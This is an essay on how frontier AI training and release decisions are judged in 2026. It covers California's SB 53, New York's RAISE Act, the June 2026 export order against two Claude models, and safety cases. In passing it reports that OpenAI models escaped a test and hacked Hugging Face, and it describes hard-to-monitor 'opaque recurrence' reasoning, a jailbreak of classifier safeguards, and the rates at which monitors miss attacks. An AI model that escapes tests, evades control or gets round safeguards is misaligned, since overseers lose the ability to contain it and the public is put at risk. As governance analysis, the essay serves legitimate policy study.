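# Judging whether a frontier AI training run or release was justified

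## What is being judged, and why nobody has the job

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A few companies build such models, and each decides for itself when to begin training one, when to use it internally and when to release it. All of these decisions impose risks on people outside the company. The companies publish their reasons, and critics dispute them. In these disputes, a decision is justified if the reasons for it are good enough given the risks it imposes on others. A justified decision can still be risky, and a decision isn't justified just because it is legal.

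OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a typical case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI wrote for its own handling of dangerous capabilities. Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of an attack), and at launch only a group of testers could use the model for such work. OpenAI also called Astra its safest model to date, as Fast Company Middle East reported in *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial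 model yet*.

Some critics focused instead on a technique called "opaque recurrence", which lets Astra do part of its reasoning in a form that people find harder to monitor. ZURB's *OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra then locked out paying users* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, calling it maybe "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

OpenAI and Shlegeris disagree about whether the safeguards were enough to make the release reasonable. They could agree on every fact here and still disagree about that, because the refusals may work well even if the reasoning is hard to read. No court, agency or panel has the task of settling the question.

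### Three decisions

OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August, weeks before the release. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the pause covered some internal development, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. So the company had made contestable choices about Astra before any customer used it.

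The first decision is whether to start a training run, which uses a lot of computing power to produce a new model or substantially improve one. Shlegeris's complaint falls under this decision because it is about how OpenAI built Astra. The second is whether to deploy the model internally, for use by the company's own staff and software agents. The last is whether to release it to customers or the public.

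A model can cause harm before it is released. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A reviewer with authority only over releases would have had no authority over that test.

A release can also happen in stages. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was the same, but customers could now leave it running unattended. Anyone judging Astra's release has to say whether launching dots counts as part of the same decision.

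### Legal, compliant and still unjustified

Suppose a company's published policy permits release once safeguards block 95 percent of a fixed set of test attacks. A new model's safeguards block 96 percent, so the company files every document the law requires and releases it. Its engineers know that a two-week delay would let hospitals patch the flaws the model finds most easily, and that the delay would cost the company very little. The company has broken no law and kept to its policy, but it had no good reason to release the model before the hospitals could patch those flaws.

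A company with good reasons for releasing a model can also break the law, for example by publishing a required report one day late.

Better testing would not close the gap. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) follow established risk standards in separating two stages. Risk analysis estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk evaluation then compares that estimate with criteria chosen beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The 95 percent in the example is such a criterion, and the company could not have established by measurement that 95 was the right number. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI has no stable scientific consensus to rely on and that the industry's emerging practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

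### The six parts of an adjudication

Adjudication means that someone other than the parties decides a contested claim, using evidence and a stated procedure. Anyone who proposes to adjudicate a dispute like the one over Astra has to settle six things.

1. The decision under review. It could be the training run, the internal use or the release, and a proposal that covers one may miss the real complaint about another.

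2. The forum, meaning who decides and when. Advance review takes place before the company acts. After-the-fact review takes place once it has acted, whether or not harm followed.

3. The test. A forum might ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, or whether the risk stays under a fixed ceiling. It might look only at marginal risk, the risk a decision adds to what would exist anyway, for example because rivals offer similar models. The same release can pass on marginal risk and fail under a ceiling.

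4. The burden and standard of proof. The burden determines which side loses if the evidence settles nothing, and the standard determines how strong the evidence must be before the forum accepts a claim. If OpenAI carried the burden, doubt about Astra's unreadable reasoning would count against the release. If the critics carried it, the same doubt would leave the release standing.

5. The evidence. A developer might submit a risk report, its published account of the risks its models pose and why it considers them acceptable. It might submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer with continuing, employee-like access, could check either one from within. The forum also needs a cut-off date: on September 22, nineteen days after the launch, OpenAI noted in the system card that it had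 updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

6. The consequence. A finding might lead to a fine, a delay, new conditions or simply a published opinion. Some remedies expire quickly. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall one that the public has downloaded.

### The powers that exist in December 2026

Governments do have powers over frontier models, and each power requires officials to answer a question. For the five powers in the table, the answer doesn't depend on whether a company had good enough reasons.

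| Power | What it involves | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks and reports, and notify the state of serious incidents | Narrower: did the developer disclose, tell the truth and follow its own framework? |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, plus registration with a state office | Narrower: the same questions, and has the developer registered? |
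| EU AI Act | Legal duties for providers of general-purpose models | Narrower: has the provider met its duties? |
| Voluntary US pre-release review | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, tests models that developers submit | Narrower: what can the model do, and how dangerous is it? |
| US export controls | The government restricts transfers of technology abroad or to foreigners | Narrower: does the transfer threaten national security or foreign policy? |

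The European duties have applied since August 2, 2025 (Wang, *Final Authority in AI Governance*, 2026). American pre-release review remained voluntary after a June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord of September. Export controls are the most forceful of the five, and the US government used them against two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026.

### California: SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

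The compute threshold is easy to check, and a developer can usually tell before training whether a run will cross it. But as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training becomes more efficient, a highly capable model can fall below the threshold. The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" at 10^25, a tenth of California's figure, and can also classify models by other criteria. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027.

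SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The statute makes a small allowance for marginal risk by letting a developer disregard information that is already public in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can't disregard information just because a rival's model also provides it.

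Of the three decisions, the statute requires the most disclosure for release. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish a report that includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This duty doesn't cover internal use, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. For internal use, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The statute requires no separate report for the decision to start a training run.

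The frontier AI framework behind these reports is a document in which a large developer describes how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews them before release or extensive internal use, and handles seven other matters. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it. SB 53 comes closest to judging a release when a framework bars release above some threshold and the company releases anyway, because the Attorney General can then sue. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The statute also requires a justification for redactions, but not for releasing a model.

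Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk materializing. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. State officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

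The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk from retaliation, and it sets careful rules of proof for their claims, though it has no comparable rule for the model itself. If an employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

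SB 53 leaves out much of what a law about justified decisions would require. A developer needs no permission to train or release a model. It doesn't have to hire an outside evaluator, only to describe its approach to using third parties. Nor does it have to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, or that waiting would have been worse. The Act's introductory findings say that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but those findings are not binding.

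### New York: the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on December 19, 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite brought the act close to California's law. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires nearly the same framework and release report. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

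The differences matter mainly to whoever enforces the law. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and it has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can write rules and add reporting requirements.

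No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This rule resembles a licence, and because it covers developing a model, it applies to the training run, which SB 53's reports do not reach. But the Act sets no safety condition for filing the statement, which consists of the company's names and addresses, its major owners and its contact people. The specific fine for not having one on file is $1,000 a day.

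The office only got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Why legislators left the job open

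The respectable explanation is that legislators did not know enough to write a test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, calls this an evidence dilemma, because regulating early may lock in bad policy while waiting may leave people exposed. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and the state checks their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has since joined OpenAI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the two laws with a similar one in Illinois, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

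That explains why there is no test of justification, but it explains less well why California dropped an audit requirement. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require these audits, though they would have produced the evidence that legislators lacked. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes a bill that the legislature weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Each explanation is probably true of different clauses.

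The Hugging Face hack has since led at least one company to change its position on SB 53. Constantin reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

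## The June 2026 order against two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest Claude models without a licence. The models had been released three days before the order. Anthropic switched both off for every user on the evening of June 12, and Commerce withdrew the order on June 30. In between, officials and the company argued about whether the release had been safe enough, but they had no agreed procedure for settling the question.

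### From the launch to the shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity project. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. If those protections failed badly enough, anyone with an account would have access to capabilities close to those of Mythos 5.

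US officials knew the launch was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the US government among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before the launch. What the officials concluded is less clear. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said the government had not objected, while a person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved. The two accounts differ, and both come from Anthropic's side.

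On June 11, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, someone from the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

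The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Commerce seems to have foreseen this problem. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

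### How an "is-informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through published rules that specify which goods, software and technology need a licence for which destinations, and it normally takes public comments before adding a new control. With an "is-informed" letter, BIS skips those steps and privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

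In his letter, Lutnick explained how the recipient can still apply for a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The order could apply to people inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

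Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries of concern.

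Both uses were new, and Mayer Brown's lawyers found three weak points:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered only model weights, the numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.
- Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export.
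- The regulation on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to every foreigner, Canadians included.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still thought the legal theory plausible. He notes that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might count as technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But that theory covers only the dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

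### The government's case

Officials could base their case on what Anthropic had written about Mythos. If the model is that capable without its safeguards, a working way to bypass them is alarming regardless of what the first people to find it did with it. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government left other companies' models alone because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

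The other complaint was about Anthropic's response to the warning. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and complained of a "lack of seriousness". A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

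Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already thin. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had earlier threatened export controls after learning that an organization abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without needing a threat, and denied that the company had refused to resolve the Amazon finding.

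These complaints combine the June 9 release with the choice to leave Fable 5 running on June 12 after a credible warning. An adjudicator would want to judge the two decisions separately, because Anthropic could have had good reasons for one and poor reasons for the other.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied that the bypass was real but didn't matter much. When it tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

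Anthropic's explanation depends on how it tunes its classifiers. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through this "safety margin" before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones reach only the margin or ambiguous requests, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behavior, and universal ones unlock a whole class of such behaviors. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor and reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

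Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, agreed. She read the Amazon report and wrote that it described capabilities defenders need and was "not a jailbreak", according to Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. But Anthropic had chosen her and shown her the report, so her review was not neutral. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

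Anthropic also objected to the standard it thought the order implied. It had said at launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

The comparison with other models is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might have obtained by developing the same method further, because the weaker models had no Mythos-level abilities to unlock. The testing in the weeks before launch is relevant to what such an attacker could have done, but it had missed Amazon's method. Fortune (2026) reports that officials heard the comparison on June 12 and were not persuaded.

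### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. The company wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem, a US official told Axios, but the National Security Agency and Commerce's testing unit, CAISI, judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic then made more.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed restricted. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place and reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

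Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was available again to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

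The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says that it blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99 percent figure covers only that method and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first fixes, although safeguards can be strong by industry standards and still fall short of what a government wants for this model. Neither account gives CAISI's results.

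Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. In an August letter, senators complained that the two sides had negotiated all this "outside of public view" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### The order as an adjudication

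Measured against the six parts of an adjudication, the June order has something in every place, but most of it is improvised.

The decision under review was never clearly defined. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. The order covered internal use as well, since Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. Mythos 5 then became available again before Fable 5, which makes much more sense if the question was who could use the model than if it was whether Fable's classifiers worked.

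The Commerce Secretary made the decision at President Trump's direction, after the models had been released and without a hearing. Anthropic argued its case in telephone calls on the afternoon of the order and in meetings after the models were taken down. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. For is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licences, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing licence applications. Several agencies did examine the models, but mostly while deciding whether to allow them back.

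Kessler's answer may not cover all the relevant law. One of the two powers Lutnick cited was the emerging-technology power, and four House members from both parties pointed out in a June 18 letter that the 2018 Act separately requires an interagency process and public notice for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had complied and, if not, on what authority it had skipped the step.

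There was no published test. The regulation refers to an "unacceptable risk" without defining how much that is for an AI model, and the "bar" set by Mythos was one anonymous official's phrase. It isn't established that officials demanded a guarantee against any bypass. Axios mentioned jailbreak-proof models only as "one option" for ending the dispute, did not attribute the idea to an official, and added that perfect resistance might be impossible. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls such a standard unattainable in practice. Whatever officials asked for in private, they accepted a safeguard that still lets the known method through in a small share of cases.

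The burden of proof fell on Anthropic, because once the letter arrived, the models stayed restricted unless the company satisfied the government. The letter set no standard of proof and no deadline for Commerce to decide, and the requirement applied "until further notice".

Anthropic says that officials gave it only a spoken account of the flaw. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, for which he pointed to CAISI. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Those tests may have been good, but Anthropic hadn't seen the findings, so on June 12 it could respond only to the report it had inferred was probably behind the order.

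The order formally imposed a licence requirement, but in practice it amounted to a worldwide recall. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only from the department that had just issued the order. A customer, Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. No judge decided whether the order was lawful. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, records that the suit ended after access returned.

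Anthropic has since proposed part of what was missing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. With the scale, both sides would have known which tests to run, and those tests take days. It wouldn't have ended the June dispute, because Anthropic would have scored Amazon's finding low on added capability and officials would have scored it high. Measuring added capability also involves comparing a model with its rivals, which favors a developer whose competitors have similar weaknesses.

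### Critics of the order, and the argument for haste

Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He mainly argued that Congress has to write standards and a process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic's complaint was also about procedure, since it supports the government having the power to block unsafe releases.

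Without published standards, outsiders could not rule out that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A White House official told Axios that the order was completely unrelated to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That may be true, but a published test applied to every developer's models would have been better evidence than the official's statement.

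Other critics worried about how developers would respond to the order. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who favor light regulation, argued that unexplained orders would make companies slow new releases, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested that companies might keep more models in-house and talk to the government less about vulnerabilities, Ma reported. If he is right, orders like this one would lead companies to keep risky models out of public view, and a power over releases wouldn't cover them.

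Some allied governments had their own reason to object, because they were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, warning that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, instead blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the order.

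A serious argument for Lutnick's order rests on the difference between the two possible mistakes. If officials shut down a safe model, customers lose some weeks of use before the company switches it back on. If they leave a dangerous one running, attackers may get into hospitals or power grids, and nobody can reverse that. On June 12 officials had a warning from a company that had invested in Anthropic and so had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The model was available to the public and, by the officials' account, its developer had declined to pause it. Writing a rule would have taken far too long, and Congress had given them no tool designed for the purpose. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who doubted much of the legal reasoning, still thought the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record.

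This is a good argument for acting before a hearing, and it might well justify a weekend's shutdown, but it gets weaker with each day after that. A shutdown can also harm security. The partners using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost it for two weeks, even though nobody had reported a bypass of that version's safeguards. Urgency also can't explain why Anthropic didn't get the evidence in writing the following week, or why Commerce set no deadline for its own review.

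The order has changed how companies treat the voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order on June 2. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer take part in the review, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't.

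## The case for letting developers decide and publish their reasons

The June order is a fair reason to leave these decisions to the companies. Officials took eighteen days to satisfy themselves about one model's safeguards, and the people who knew most about those safeguards worked at Anthropic. Some people conclude that a developer should decide whether to train or release a model, as long as it announces in advance what would make it stop and publishes its reasons when it goes ahead.

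A developer has seen its model fail and succeed on thousands of tests, including many it will never publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it. It also says that few outside organisations can yet carry out these assessments rigorously and securely.

A developer can also act on the day it learns of a problem. This matters most for training runs and internal use, where outsiders may not know there is anything to stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training after their models misbehaved, without having to wait for a hearing.

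Published thresholds are supposed to stop a company from always finding a reason to go ahead, because the company commits itself before it has a finished model and customers waiting for it. Employees and journalists can then compare what the company promised with what it did, as can California's Attorney General under SB 53.

### From a capability test to a signature

Most company frameworks have two stages, according to the Forum. The company first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests those, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how this works in practice:

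1. Anthropic names a threshold. One of them is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Its staff test whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. If it has, Anthropic applies safeguards, such as classifiers and security controls against theft of the model's weights.
4. Staff estimate the risk that is left and draft a Risk Report. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.
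5. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

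In the fourth step, Anthropic promises to answer in public the question that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out. The answer may come late, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. A new public model gets its own analysis at release only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, so staff may use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads the reasons.

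The public also sees only a redacted version of the report, while at least 200 employees receive it in full. Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are serious enough to keep readers from judging the conclusions.

### A small safety case

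Anthropic's policy used to list the controls each level of capability required. For future models it now mainly calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. A safety case lays out that argument so that a reader can see how its parts depend on each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual kinds of argument: the model can't do the dangerous thing, safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try.

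Suppose a company relies on safeguards to justify releasing a model that could otherwise help an amateur make a biological weapon.

- **Top claim:** releasing the model to the public won't significantly raise the chance that an amateur makes such a weapon.
- **First sub-claim:** a classifier blocks almost all dangerous requests. In tests it stopped 990 out of 1,000.
- **Second sub-claim:** a separate monitor catches most of what gets past the classifier, in time to close the account. It caught 47 of 50 conversations that testers had slipped past the classifier.
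- **Third sub-claim:** an amateur can't steal the model and run it without these safeguards. Hired attackers tried for a month and failed.

The classifier misses 1 percent of dangerous requests and the monitor misses 6 percent of those. If the two fail independently, about 6 in 10,000 get through both.

A defeater is a fact that would stop the evidence from supporting the claim. Suppose the company trained the classifier and the monitor on the same collection of sample attacks. A request that gets past one will tend to get past the other. In the worst case, the monitor catches nothing that the classifier misses, and 1 request in 100 gets through, about seventeen times as many as the company calculated. The classifier might also catch less than 99 percent of a new kind of attack. The company could retrain the monitor on different data and test again, or limit the release to vetted users. If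 it can do neither, it has to give up the top claim.

A layout like this would have helped in June, because officials could have pointed to the sub-claim that Amazon's finding undermined, and Anthropic could have replied to that. But reviewers need to know which flaws to look for. The Forum lists common ones, including treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety, which is the weakness of the month-long theft test above. The company also decides for itself how large an increase in risk counts as "significant".

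### Amodei's "race to the top"

Self-judgment by one careful company would do little good if its rivals were careless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds commercially puts pressure on its rivals to match it. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it has published, and they compete with it for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

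Amodei admits a tension in this. The pressure is stronger if the careful company is in the lead, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly, but that its record still validates the strategy.

Some of the record supports Amodei. Company frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the White House Accord advocated similar steps for the industry. In both cases, however, governments helped spread the practice. Amodei's story about recruits involves competition alone, and the evidence for it is his own recollection.

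### Anthropic's record in 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

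Anthropic gives a fuller reason in its new policy: the danger to society depends on all the leading developers, so if the careful ones paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, or if every competitor that will soon match it has strong safeguards that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. The first condition may hardly ever be met, since Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

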